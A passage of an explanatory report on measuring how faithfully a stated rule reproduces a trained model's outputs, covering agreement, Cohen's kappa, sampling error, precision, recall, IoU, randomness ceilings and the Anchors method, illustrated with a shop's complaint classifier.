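# Measuring how faithfully a stated rule matches a model's actual concept use

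## What is compared when a rule is checked against a model

Rule fidelity is the degree to which an explicit rule reproduces the outputs of a trained model. The model might be a neural network that sorts customer messages into complaints and everything else, or a chatbot that complies with some requests and refuses others. The rule is a statement, in logic, computer code or ordinary language, of when the model gives each output. People want a readable rule because the model itself is usually a very large collection of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers can partly test whether the rule fits the model by running both on the same inputs and looking at where their outputs differ.

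The rule has to match the model's concept use, meaning how the model actually sorts inputs, including inputs nobody has tried yet. A test can cover only a sample of those inputs.

### The parts of the comparison

For example, a shop might use a model, f, to mark some incoming messages as complaints. Someone proposes a rule, g, to describe what f does: it marks a message as a complaint if and only if the message reports a problem with an order. The shop needs a few more things to test g against f.

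The comparison needs test inputs, a simulator and a score. The test inputs here are 1,000 messages from the usual mail that weren't used to produce the rule (held-out inputs). The simulator is a person, a program or a second model that uses the rule to predict the model's output for each message. The score turns the 1,000 pairs of outputs and predictions into a number. The simplest score, agreement, is the share of messages for which f(x) = s(g, x), where f(x) is 1 if the model marks message x and 0 if it doesn't, and s(g, x) is the simulator's prediction for x given the rule g. The choice of simulator matters little when the rule is code, because the simulator only runs it, but it does matter when the rule is an English sentence.

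The comparison must also specify the model's cut-off, because most classifiers compute a number and then apply a cut-off to it. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) therefore treats an extracted rule as a description of the network together with its decision procedure, for instance "predict the class when the output exceeds 0.5". If the shop raises its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8, the classifier marks fewer messages, and a rule that fitted before may no longer fit, even though the network's weights have not changed.

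Here is what the shop finds on its 1,000 messages:

| | Model marks the message | Model does not mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts "complaint" | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Rule predicts "not a complaint" | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule and the model both mark 60 messages. They differ on another 60, of which 20 are marked only by the rule and 40 only by the model. Each of these differences is a counterexample. The 20 might include a cheerful note about a chipped mug that the customer has already glued, and the 40 might include an angry message about unanswered emails that doesn't mention an order.

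Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called the two kinds of mismatch between a rule and the network errors of omission and errors of commission. They attributed these errors mainly to the many weak connections that the rules leave out, which are negligible individually but have effects that add up. They wrote that there is no way to limit the kinds of differences that will appear without copying the network outright.

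### "If" and "if and only if"

How many of those 60 messages count against the rule depends on whether it uses "if", "only if" or "if and only if". The rule "*if* a message reports that something went wrong with an order, the model marks it" would have 20 counterexamples, because the model fails to mark 20 of the 80 messages that report a problem. The 40 messages that only the model marks would not count, because an "if" rule doesn't cover messages that report no problem. Those 40 would be the counterexamples, and the 20 would not, if the rule were "the model marks a message *only if* it reports that something went wrong with an order". An "if and only if" rule combines both conditions, so all 60 messages count against it.

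Craven's thesis contains a toy network in which one can check this by hand. It has five yes/no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and its output switches on when the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to more than 9. One valid rule is that if inputs 1 and 2 are "yes" and input 5 is "no", the output is on. The weights then sum to at least 6 + 4 = 10, and inputs 3 and 4 cannot lower the sum. As an "if" rule, this has no exceptions. But the network switches on for 8 of the 32 possible inputs, and the rule covers only 4 of them. Read as "if and only if", the same rule is wrong about the other 4. A complete description of the network requires all three of the rules that Craven lists, plus the condition that the output is otherwise off.

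The literature uses both readings, and does not always state which. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a one-way implication from a condition on the input to a condition on the output, which holds for a network only if no input violates it. Wurm treats whether a set of such rules determines the output for every input as a separate question. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the "if and only if" reading. Its rules accept or reject every possible string of symbols, and its fidelity score subtracts every string that only the rule or only the network accepts. A rule that does well on Wurm's test can do badly on this score because it applies to very few inputs.

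### Where rules come from

Some rules come from an algorithm that either works through a network unit by unit or fits a readable rule to the network's outputs without examining its internals. These rules are usually formal enough for a computer to run.

To produce other rules, a person or a second model reads a few dozen decisions by the model being studied and writes down what those decisions seem to have in common. The result is typically a sentence like the one about orders.

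Finally, if the model is a language model, one can ask it when it marks a message as a complaint and treat the reply as another candidate rule. The fact that the model gave the rule is not by itself evidence that the rule fits.

The vocabulary for scoring all of these comes from work on extracting rules by algorithm. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the field to 1988, when Gallant used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system and needed if-then rules to explain the system's inferences. In the same year, Saito and Nakano published a method that searched through combinations of input conditions and tested each one on the network. Because the number of combinations grows very quickly, they capped the number of conditions per rule. Craven shows that this cap can produce false rules. If the network requires one feature to be present and three others to be absent, the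 procedure may accept a rule that mentions only two of the absences. Rules therefore need to be scored against the network even when they were extracted from it.

Towell and Shavlik gave an early explicit definition of fidelity in 1993, though the word may already have been in use. They defined it as how well the extracted rules mimic the network they came from, and they wanted faithful rules for understanding the network and transferring its knowledge to another system. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) established the term. Its four criteria, as restated by Bewley (2020), are fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether the rules stay stable under reasonable changes in training conditions) and comprehensibility (which might be measured by counting the rules and their conditions). Nearly a decade after the survey, Zhou still described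 these criteria as the field's prevailing framework.

TREPAN, an algorithm from 1996, built fidelity into the extraction itself. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, start by discarding the correct answers in the training data and putting the network's own outputs in their place. The algorithm then grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the input. Where it runs short of examples it makes up new inputs and looks up the network's output for those as well. At every step it extends the tree at the node with the largest value of

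reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at that node and fidelity is the estimated agreement between tree and network there. In other words, it works where the most disagreement is left to remove. For the final grade the two researchers used the percentage of test examples on which tree and network give the same class, which is what this report calls agreement.

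### Fidelity is not accuracy

Suppose the shop's model marks a message as a complaint exactly when it contains an exclamation mark. It marks "Thank you so much!" but does not mark "The kettle caught fire." The rule "the model marks a message if and only if it contains an exclamation mark" then has perfect fidelity. The rule is a very poor way to identify complaints, but it is what the shop needs to know about its model.

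Zhou writes the two quantities side by side. With h(x) for the correct answer, and in the notation used above:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[s(g, x) ≠ f(x)]

accuracy of the rule = 1 − Prob[s(g, x) ≠ h(x)]

Fidelity compares the rule's answers with the model's, while accuracy compares them with the correct answers. If an input that the model gets wrong is added to the test set, the rule can't match both. Its accuracy falls if it follows the model, and its fidelity falls if it gives the correct answer. A rule with 100% fidelity therefore has the same accuracy as the model. The shop's table contains only f and s. Nobody has yet decided which of the 1,000 messages really are complaints, and measuring fidelity doesn't require it.

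Zhou proposes choosing the criteria according to the rule's purpose. Someone who is using the network only to get a good, readable classifier should drop fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should drop accuracy. This seems right, and it implies that being more accurate than the model is a defect in a rule meant to explain the model, because the two must disagree somewhere.

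Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from networks that recognise promoters, the short DNA sequences that initiate the expression of a gene. On the training examples, the rules from their preferred method matched the networks 99% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the network was wrong. Both figures can hold because the networks made very few mistakes on these examples. On a second DNA task, the rules matched the networks 93% of the time overall and 31% of the time when the network was wrong. The rules reproduced the networks' correct answers but left out most of their mistakes, so anyone reading them to find those mistakes would have been wrongly reassured.

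The TREPAN results show the same thing on test data. On a promoter task, the networks were right on 90.6% of examples, the extracted trees were right on 87.6%, and tree and network agreed on 85.7%. So the trees matched the correct labels slightly more often than they matched the networks they were supposed to describe. Because there are only two classes, these figures imply that tree and network were both wrong on a little under 4% of examples, so the trees reproduced only about two fifths of the networks' errors and added a good many of their own.

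A model's accuracy doesn't show that a rule extracted from it is faithful, either. Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of network to recognise strings of 0s and 1s that fit a given pattern, after deliberately mislabelling four of the training strings. One network classified 99% of strings correctly, but the rule they extracted from it agreed with it on only 40%. This was a single run, and the other four kinds of network yielded rules with fidelity of 0.99 or better for the same pattern. The extraction was at least partly at fault, because fidelity improved when the algorithm divided the network's internal states more finely.

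Wurm avoids "fidelity" as a name for properties of rule sets because authors often use such terms for a match with the training data rather than with the network. A reported fidelity is therefore worth checking to see whether it was measured against the network or the training data.

### Rules in ordinary language

All the rules from the 1990s made unambiguous predictions for any given input. With a rule like "something went wrong with an order", it is unclear whether the rule covers a parcel that came a day late, a customer who ordered the wrong size, or a discount code that failed at the checkout, so that no order was ever placed. The simulator is the person or system that decides whether the rule applies in each case.

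These decisions change the counts in the table. Suppose that 15 of the 20 messages that only the rule marks come from people whose parcel arrived a day late, and that the simulator counted lateness as something going wrong. A stricter simulator predicts "not a complaint" for those 15. If it changes nothing else, the number of messages that only the rule marks falls from 20 to 5, the number that neither marks rises from 880 to 895, and the counterexamples drop from 60 to 45. The model and the wording of the rule are the same in both cases, so the table compares the model with one reading of the rule rather than with the rule itself.

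Making a rule precise enough to check can also change what it claims. Wurm discusses rules of the form "if the first input is big and the second is small, the output is big", which nobody can check as written because "big" is undefined. He interprets them as checkable statements about direction: if the first input doesn't fall and the second doesn't rise, the output doesn't fall. This version is weaker in one respect, because a network whose output never changes would satisfy it, yet few people would say that such a network's output is big when the first input is big.

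Besides interpreting a rule differently, simulators can make mistakes when applying it. A tired annotator may skip a line, or a language model acting as simulator may misread a sarcastic message. Such mistakes usually lower a good rule's score, but a simulator can also raise a score. Most people and most language models have a fair idea of what a complaint looks like before they see any rule. A simulator that relies on that idea may predict the shop's model quite well from a vague or even wrong rule, and the score then partly reflects the simulator's general knowledge. The shop can get a rough idea of the size of these problems with two simple checks. It can have two simulators apply the same rule to the same messages and count how often they differ, and it can ask a simulator for predictions without showing it the rule. If removing the rule barely changes the score, the rule was contributing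 little to it.

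## Agreement on held-out inputs

Agreement is the share of test inputs for which f(x) = s(g, x). In the shop's table it comes to (60 + 880) / 1,000, or 94%.

This figure is a fair estimate only if nobody used the 1,000 messages to write the rule. Someone who has read fifty of the model's decisions can always write a rule that fits all fifty, if necessary by listing exceptions. Messages also stop being held out once someone rewords the rule to remove counterexamples found among them. Choosing the best of many rules also inflates the score. Suppose the shop tries 50 rules that would each agree with the model on 94% of all its mail, and that their errors are unrelated. The highest-scoring rule will typically reach nearly 96% on the 1,000 messages, and the shop would need fresh messages to find out that it is no better than the others.

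### Agreement by chance

The model marks only 100 of the 1,000 messages, so the rule "the model never marks a message" agrees with it on 90% of them, even though that rule describes nothing about complaints. The rule about orders, at 94%, is only four percentage points better.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare two people sorting the same items, corrects for this. It is

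κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if the rule and the model each kept marking the same share of messages but were otherwise unrelated. The rule marks 8% of messages and the model marks 10%. By chance they would both mark 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 of the messages and both leave 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828 unmarked, so pₑ = 0.836. Then

κ = (0.940 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.104 / 0.164 ≈ 0.63

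The rule achieves about 63% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. The "never" rule gets 0 because its observed and expected agreement are both 90%.

*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) used kappa to measure how well rules learned from the original data and rules learned from the model's own decisions agreed with the model. The rules learned from the model's decisions had an equal or higher average kappa in all but two cases. This is unsurprising, since the original labels contain no information about the model's mistakes. The choice of rule-learning method made a more visible difference on the training data than on the test data, so someone who looked only at the training data would have overestimated its importance.

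Kappa still depends on how many messages the model marks. The shop's rule catches 60% of the messages that the model marks and wrongly marks about 2.2% of the rest. If those two rates stayed the same but the model marked only 1% of the mail, agreement would rise to 97.4% and kappa would fall to about 0.31. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of positives is therefore risky. On one well-known scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", which would include the shop's rule, but the cut-offs are based on their creators' opinion rather than evidence.

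Kappa also doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. The rule marks 20 fewer messages than the model, so the two would disagree on at least 20 messages even if the model also marked every message the rule marks. The other 40 of the 60 counterexamples arise because the rule marks some messages that the model doesn't. Some researchers prefer a score that gives no credit for messages that neither marks, of which there are 880 here. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), for instance, measured the fidelity of extracted decision trees with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

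### Sampling error

A different 1,000 messages would have given a slightly different result. If agreement is a on n independent inputs, its standard error is about √(a(1 − a)/n), which here is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0075. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval for agreement on the shop's usual mail is roughly 92.5% to 95.5%. Kappa is more uncertain. Its standard error is roughly that of agreement divided by 1 − pₑ, or about 0.046, which gives an interval from about 0.54 to 0.72.

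These intervals can mislead when the shop compares two rules on the same messages. Suppose a second rule agrees with the model on 95% of them, ten messages more than the first. The two intervals overlap heavily, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often each rule matches the model where the two rules differ. If they differ on only ten messages and the second rule matches the model on all ten, chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 500 tries. If they differ on 110 messages and the second rule matches the model on 60 of them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

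Finding no disagreements at all does not establish that there are none. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A rule that matched the model on all 1,000 messages could therefore still disagree with it on 0.3% of the mail, or 30 messages a week for a shop that receives 10,000.

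By the same calculation, a test can easily miss a small group of inputs. Suppose 0.1% of the shop's messages are in Portuguese. A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none of them, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The shop needs about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of drawing even one, and it could easily dismiss a single counterexample as an oddity. Even if the rule were wrong about every Portuguese message, its overall agreement would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. The shop would have to draw 100,000 messages at random to get about 100 in Portuguese, so it would do better to collect them deliberately.

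These bounds hold only if the inputs are independent. If the 1,000 messages came from 100 customers who each sent ten nearly identical ones, the sample would contain little more than 100 distinct cases, and the bound after a perfect score would be closer to 3% than to 0.3%. The bounds also apply only to mail from the same source as the sample, and they don't guarantee fidelity if the data change.

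### Comparing labels or probabilities

Agreement as defined above compares labels and ignores how close the model's score is to the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, the model marks messages it scores at 0.51 and 0.99, and a rule that marks both counts as agreeing equally on each. The shop can learn more by looking up the model's scores for the 60 counterexamples. If most of them are between 0.45 and 0.55, the rule and the model differ mainly on borderline messages. If many of the 40 messages that only the model marks have a score of 0.99, the rule is probably missing something that strongly affects the model's scores.

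A rule that produces probabilities of its own allows a direct comparison. *BELLATREX* (2022), a method for explaining single predictions of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), defines fidelity on an input x as

F(x) = 1 − ‖ŷ − ȳ‖₂

where ŷ is the forest's prediction and ȳ is the explanation's. For a single probability this is 1 minus the absolute difference, so an explanation that gives 0.6 where the forest gives 0.9 gets a fidelity of 0.7, even though both would lead to the same label. The method also picks its settings separately for each input by maximising F(x). This is reasonable for an explanation of one prediction, but the resulting score is no longer a held-out test, and it gives little indication of how the same explanation would do on another input.

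Correlation is another common way to compare probabilities, but it ignores scale. If a rule's probability is always half the model's, their correlation is 1, yet the rule's probability never exceeds 0.5, so the rule never marks a message. When the output is a quantity such as a price, there are no labels to compare, so *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* uses the mean squared difference between the two predictions.

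The right comparison depends on what the rule claims. The rule "The model marks a message if and only if it reports a problem with an order" is about labels, so the shop should test it on labels. If staff answer messages in order of the model's score, a description of how the shop handles its mail has to get the scores roughly right too. A plain-language rule rarely supplies scores. The shop could ask the simulator how confident it is in each prediction, but those numbers would partly measure the simulator's own confidence.

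### Models that do not always agree with themselves

We have assumed so far that the model always gives the same output for the same message, but many models don't. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. No rule can match every output in that case, so even the best possible rule scores below 100%.

*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) estimates this ceiling for spiking neural networks, which process information as brief pulses. The paper's networks convert each image into a new random set of pulses on every query, so the same image can get different labels. Let p_c(x) be the probability that one query on image x returns label c. A rule that always predicts the most likely label for x matches the label from a single query with probability max_c p_c(x), and no rule can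 do better. The ceiling is the average of this probability over the test images.

Moshruba and Parsa estimated the ceiling on agreement by querying the network 25 times on each image and recording how often it returned its most frequent label. On held-out images, the ceiling was 0.997 for handwritten digits, 0.959 for pictures of clothing and 0.809 for small photographs. Even a perfect description of the photograph network would therefore agree with it only about 81% of the time.

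The estimate is slightly too high when several labels are almost equally likely, because the same 25 queries determine both the most frequent label and its share. If the model is equally likely to give either of two labels for an image, the true ceiling is 50%, but the more frequent label will on average take up about 58% of the 25 queries. Running the model just twice and counting how often the outputs match underestimates the ceiling. If the model gives one label 80% of the time and another 20%, the best rule agrees with it 80% of the time, but two runs agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

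Ignoring the ceiling can make a model seem harder to describe than it is. Moshruba and Parsa trained ordinary networks to copy two digit-recognising networks, one spiking and one ordinary, then compared each copy with its original on images of random noise. With one copying method, agreement was 0.600 for the ordinary network and 0.378 for the spiking one. Dividing by the spiking network's ceiling on those images, 0.636, raises its agreement to 0.595, so nearly all of the apparent difference came from that network's own randomness.

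If the shop's model were random in this way and agreement could reach at most 96%, the rule about orders, at 94%, would have little room for improvement. The "never" rule would still get 90%, so the useful range would run from 90% to 96%, and the rule about orders would cover four of those six points. The shop could instead compare the rule with the model's most frequent label over many runs. That would remove most of the randomness, but the score would then describe the model's typical output rather than its output on a single run.

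### A standard with several parts

Because each of these scores has gaps, some researchers combine them. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set four requirements for calling a rule faithful. The models they studied receive a table in which some rows have labels, and predict the labels of the remaining rows without any training on that particular table. The requirements, which they applied to held-out rows from 49 classification datasets, were these:

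| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The rule's probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's | Rules that get the labels right but not the pattern of the model's confidence |
| The rule's accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's | Rules that match the model on average but do worse on hard examples |
| Kappa between the rule's labels and the model's is at least 0.8 | Rules that are as accurate as the model but right on different examples, and rules that agree with it by chance |
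| The rule still matches after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network it names | Rules that depend on parts of the network they do not mention |

The shop's rule would fail the kappa requirement. Unlike the other requirements, the accuracy requirement doesn't measure fidelity, so it needs the kappa requirement alongside it. The intervention requirement addresses a limit of comparing outputs. As *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) also points out, a rule and a model can make the same predictions without reaching them in the same way.

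The best-performing rule describes a model called TabICLv2. The rule averages the network's internal representations of the labelled rows in each class, then assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. It was right on 85.4% of rows, compared with 86.4% for the model, and Biloš and colleagues list it as meeting all four requirements. But it gets the model's confidence badly wrong. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, was 0.463, while the model's was 0.042. The rule could still pass the correlation test because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

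For TabPFNv2, the candidate rule is a weighted vote. The network gives each labelled row a weight at one late layer, and the rule adds up the weights for each label. The vote's correlation with the model averaged 0.89, and it passed on datasets with few or moderately many classes. It failed on ten-class datasets of handwritten digits, where the correlation was only 0.71 to 0.76. Over all 49 datasets, the vote was 5.0 points less accurate than the model, exceeding the 3-point limit. A similar vote for a third model, Mitra, also exceeded the limit, with a gap of 4.5 points, and Biloš and colleagues say it does not fully meet their standard.

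They also tested regression versions of the models. The rule based on class averages failed for TabICLv2. They list the vote as passing for TabPFNv2, although the vote's average correlation over the ten datasets was 0.745. Excluding a dataset on forest fires, on which the model itself had learned nothing useful, raises the average to about 0.89.

Biloš and colleagues also count the datasets on which each rule passes. The TabPFNv2 vote passes on 40 of 49 and the TabICLv2 rule on 43 of 49. These counts cover only correlation and accuracy, and the cut-offs are conventional. Varying the correlation cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 and the accuracy limit from 1 to 5 points gives counts of 32 to 43 for the vote and 38 to 46 for the TabICLv2 rule.

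The intervention result listed for TabPFNv2 is weaker than the requirement suggests. Replacing the late layer's weights with equal ones reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. This shows that the weights are necessary for the model's accuracy, but not that they are enough to produce its predictions.

Label agreement can be a poor guide to which model a rule describes, as other figures from the same study show. The vote taken from TabPFNv2 gave the same label as TabPFNv2 on 87.4% of rows, and the same label as TabICLv2 on 86.2%. TabPFNv2 predicted TabICLv2's labels slightly better (93.4% of rows) than TabICLv2's own rule did (92.2%), although according to Biloš and colleagues the two models reach their predictions in different ways. The models agree partly because both are right on about 86% of rows, and they must give the same label wherever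 both are right.

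## Precision, recall and coverage

The shop's 94% agreement looks high partly because its mail contains so many messages that neither the rule nor the model marks. Precision and recall leave out those 880 messages and count the two kinds of disagreement separately. Precision is the share of the rule's marked messages that the model also marks, and recall is the share of the model's marked messages that the rule also marks:

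precision = 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

recall = 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

Two common scores combine them. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the lower of the two values. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the number of messages that both mark by the number that at least one of them marks:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

IoU = 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 0.50

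A rule can therefore agree with the model on 94% of messages and still have an IoU of only 0.50. The "never" rule, which had 90% agreement, has a recall and IoU of 0, and its precision is undefined because it marks no messages. Reporting either F1 or IoU is enough, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) and the two therefore always rank rules in the same order.

Precision is the right measure for the "if" version of the shop's rule, and recall for the "only if" version. The "if and only if" version requires both to be high, which F1 and IoU measure.

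A one-way rule should also be measured by its coverage, the share of all inputs for which it makes a prediction. The "if and only if" rule covers every message, because it predicts "not a complaint" for everything it doesn't mark. The "if" rule covers only the 80 messages that report a problem with an order, or 8% of the mail. It makes no prediction for the other 920, including 40 that the model marks.

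Precision and recall have larger sampling errors than agreement because each uses only part of the sample. Here, precision uses 80 messages and recall uses 100, so the 95% intervals are roughly 65% to 85% for precision and 50% to 70% for recall.

### Narrower and broader rules

Suppose the shop also tries a narrower and a broader version of its rule on the same 1,000 messages:

| The model marks a message if and only if it reports | Rule marks | Both mark | Precision | Recall | IoU | Agreement |
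|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a problem with an order, and asks for a refund | 30 | 28 | 93% | 28% | 0.27 | 92.6% |
| a problem with an order | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% | 0.50 | 94.0% |
| a problem with an order or with customer service | 150 | 90 | 60% | 90% | 0.56 | 93.0% |

The narrowest rule has the best precision and the broadest has the best recall. Different rules also score best on agreement and IoU. The broadest rule marks 70 more messages than the original, and the model marks 30 of them. This adds 40 errors and removes 30, so agreement falls. IoU rises because the rule now catches most of the messages that the model marks.

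Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce the number of messages it matches, so coverage and recall never rise. The effect on precision depends on which messages the condition removes. If the shop added "and arrived on a Tuesday", precision would probably stay at about 75%. In practice precision tends to rise, because people and algorithms pick conditions that remove counterexamples. The improvement may be less certain than it looks, because a precision of 28 out of 30 has a 95% interval from about 79% to 98%.

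If one reads the three rules as one-way "if" rules, their coverage is 3%, 8% and 15%. Coverage also limits recall, because

precision × coverage = recall × (share of inputs that the model marks)

For the original rule, both sides equal 0.06. The model marks 10% of the mail, so a rule that covers 3% cannot have a recall above 30%, however precise it is. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Nothing Else Matters* that, at the extreme, a rule that fits only the example it came from is perfectly precise but useless.

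### Which measures notice a bad rule

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the measures used to score short descriptions of single neurons. A neuron is a unit of a neural network that produces a number, called its activation, for every input. A description such as "pets" works as the rule that the neuron is active if and only if the image shows a pet. The researchers found that 19 earlier studies had scored such descriptions in many different ways, often without justifying the choice.

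Their introductory example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the first three. Four candidate descriptions then score as follows:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on pictures of pets, recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, because any description that fits every activating picture gets perfect recall, however broad it is. Precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score, because it ignores activating pictures that the description doesn't fit. Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all the other descriptions.

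Evaluators can measure recall alone without intending to. They often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that the resulting score is recall. If the shop gave its staff only the 100 messages that the model marks and asked whether each fits "a message from a customer", they would say yes every time.

To test a larger set of measures, the researchers started with the correct labels for a concept and damaged them in two ways. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A useful measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001,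 on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. They applied this standard to real neurons from vision and language models and to idealised neurons that match a concept exactly.

Five of the 18 measures passed. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell, for those five and four that failed:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
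| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy (here, agreement) | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen active input scores higher than a randomly chosen inactive one, counting ties as half. Cosine similarity treats the activations and the labels as two lists of numbers and measures the angle between them. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision over all cut-offs. Two further measures gave inconclusive results, and the other seven also failed.

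Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a model marks one message in 10,000. A rule that catches only half of these still agrees with the model on 99.995% of messages, and a rule that marks twice as many messages as it should agrees on 99.99%. In both cases, agreement drops by less than 0.001, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Cohen's kappa was not among the 18 measures, but it would fall from 1 to about 0.67 in both cases, so it would also detect these errors.

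A good measure can give misleading results if the test inputs are poorly chosen. Correlation passes the extra-labels test on a random sample, but it failed when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, a sampling method used in work on plain-language explanations of GPT-2 neurons. The shop could make the same mistake. If it tested its rule on all 100 marked messages but only 100 of the 900 unmarked ones, it would expect to find only about two of the 20 messages that only the rule marks, and precision would appear to be about 96% instead of 75%. The shop can correct this by counting each sampled unmarked message nine times.

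Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known functions to test how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, F1 and IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did almost as well as IoU, probably because many wrong descriptions named unrelated concepts rather than slightly narrower ones. Precision's weakness matters most when the competing rules are versions of each other, as the shop's are.

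### How Anchors searches for a precise rule

An "if" rule that aims to describe only part of a model's behaviour should not lose points for leaving out the rest. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which introduced a method for explaining single predictions, therefore uses precision and coverage. The method looks for a condition that is enough to produce the model's prediction, almost regardless of everything else in the input.

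Suppose the shop's model marks the message "The kettle arrived cracked and nobody answers my emails." The basic search works like this:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every message.
2. Make a list of candidate rules by adding one condition, such as "contains *cracked*" or "contains *nobody*".
3. For each candidate, generate variations of the message that keep the words in the rule and change some of the others, such as "The vase came cracked and somebody likes my letters."
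4. Run the model on the variations. The share that it marks is the candidate's estimated precision.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest precision. If it passes the threshold, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 and add another condition.

If the model marked 88% of the variations that keep "cracked", and 97% of those that keep both "cracked" and "nobody", the search would stop after two conditions and return the rule "if a message contains *cracked* and *nobody*, the model marks it".

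In symbols, a rule A that applies to the original input x has precision

prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0]

where z is a random variation of x to which A also applies. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95. Since sampling only gives an estimate, they require P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of error. The two numbers do different jobs: τ allows the rule to have some exceptions, while δ allows for an unlucky sample. To save queries, the algorithm concentrates on the candidate with the highest estimated precision and the rival that could still turn out to be better. It keeps sampling from both until it can separate them or the remaining difference is negligible.

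Many rules may pass the threshold, and the method's objective is to find the one with the greatest coverage. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, keeps this objective. The basic search looks only for a short rule, because fewer conditions usually mean more coverage. However, the one-condition rule "contains *defective*" might apply to fewer messages than the two-condition rule "contains *not* and *working*".

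Some of the rules the method finds are informative because they are so short. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the word "What" was enough to make a visual question-answering system answer "dog" to many questions about one photograph, including one about the floor. A few rules can also cover many inputs when a model behaves simply on most of them. In the 2016 experiments, two high-precision rules covered 65% of the cases in an income dataset, and two others covered 81% in a dataset on hospital readmissions.

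Anchors measures precision on variations of an input, which may not resemble the inputs the model normally receives. In the 2018 paper's text examples, the method replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, note that the official software instead replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word. Each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of being replaced, so many variations are meaningless and may mislead the classifier. In their example, the method returns the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" for a positive restaurant review, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The 0.97 was measured on damaged copies of that review, and the rule's precision on other people's reviews might be higher or lower.

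The method has some theoretical support on simple models. In *A Sea of Words* (2022), Lopardo and colleagues analysed a version that considers every possible rule. They showed that, for classifiers that add up a weight for each word, its rules include only words that push the model towards its prediction, starting with those that push hardest. The faster search in the official software lacks this guarantee. In one of their tests, "indie" appeared in four of the rules even though the model did not depend on that word.

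### Explanations that change from input to input

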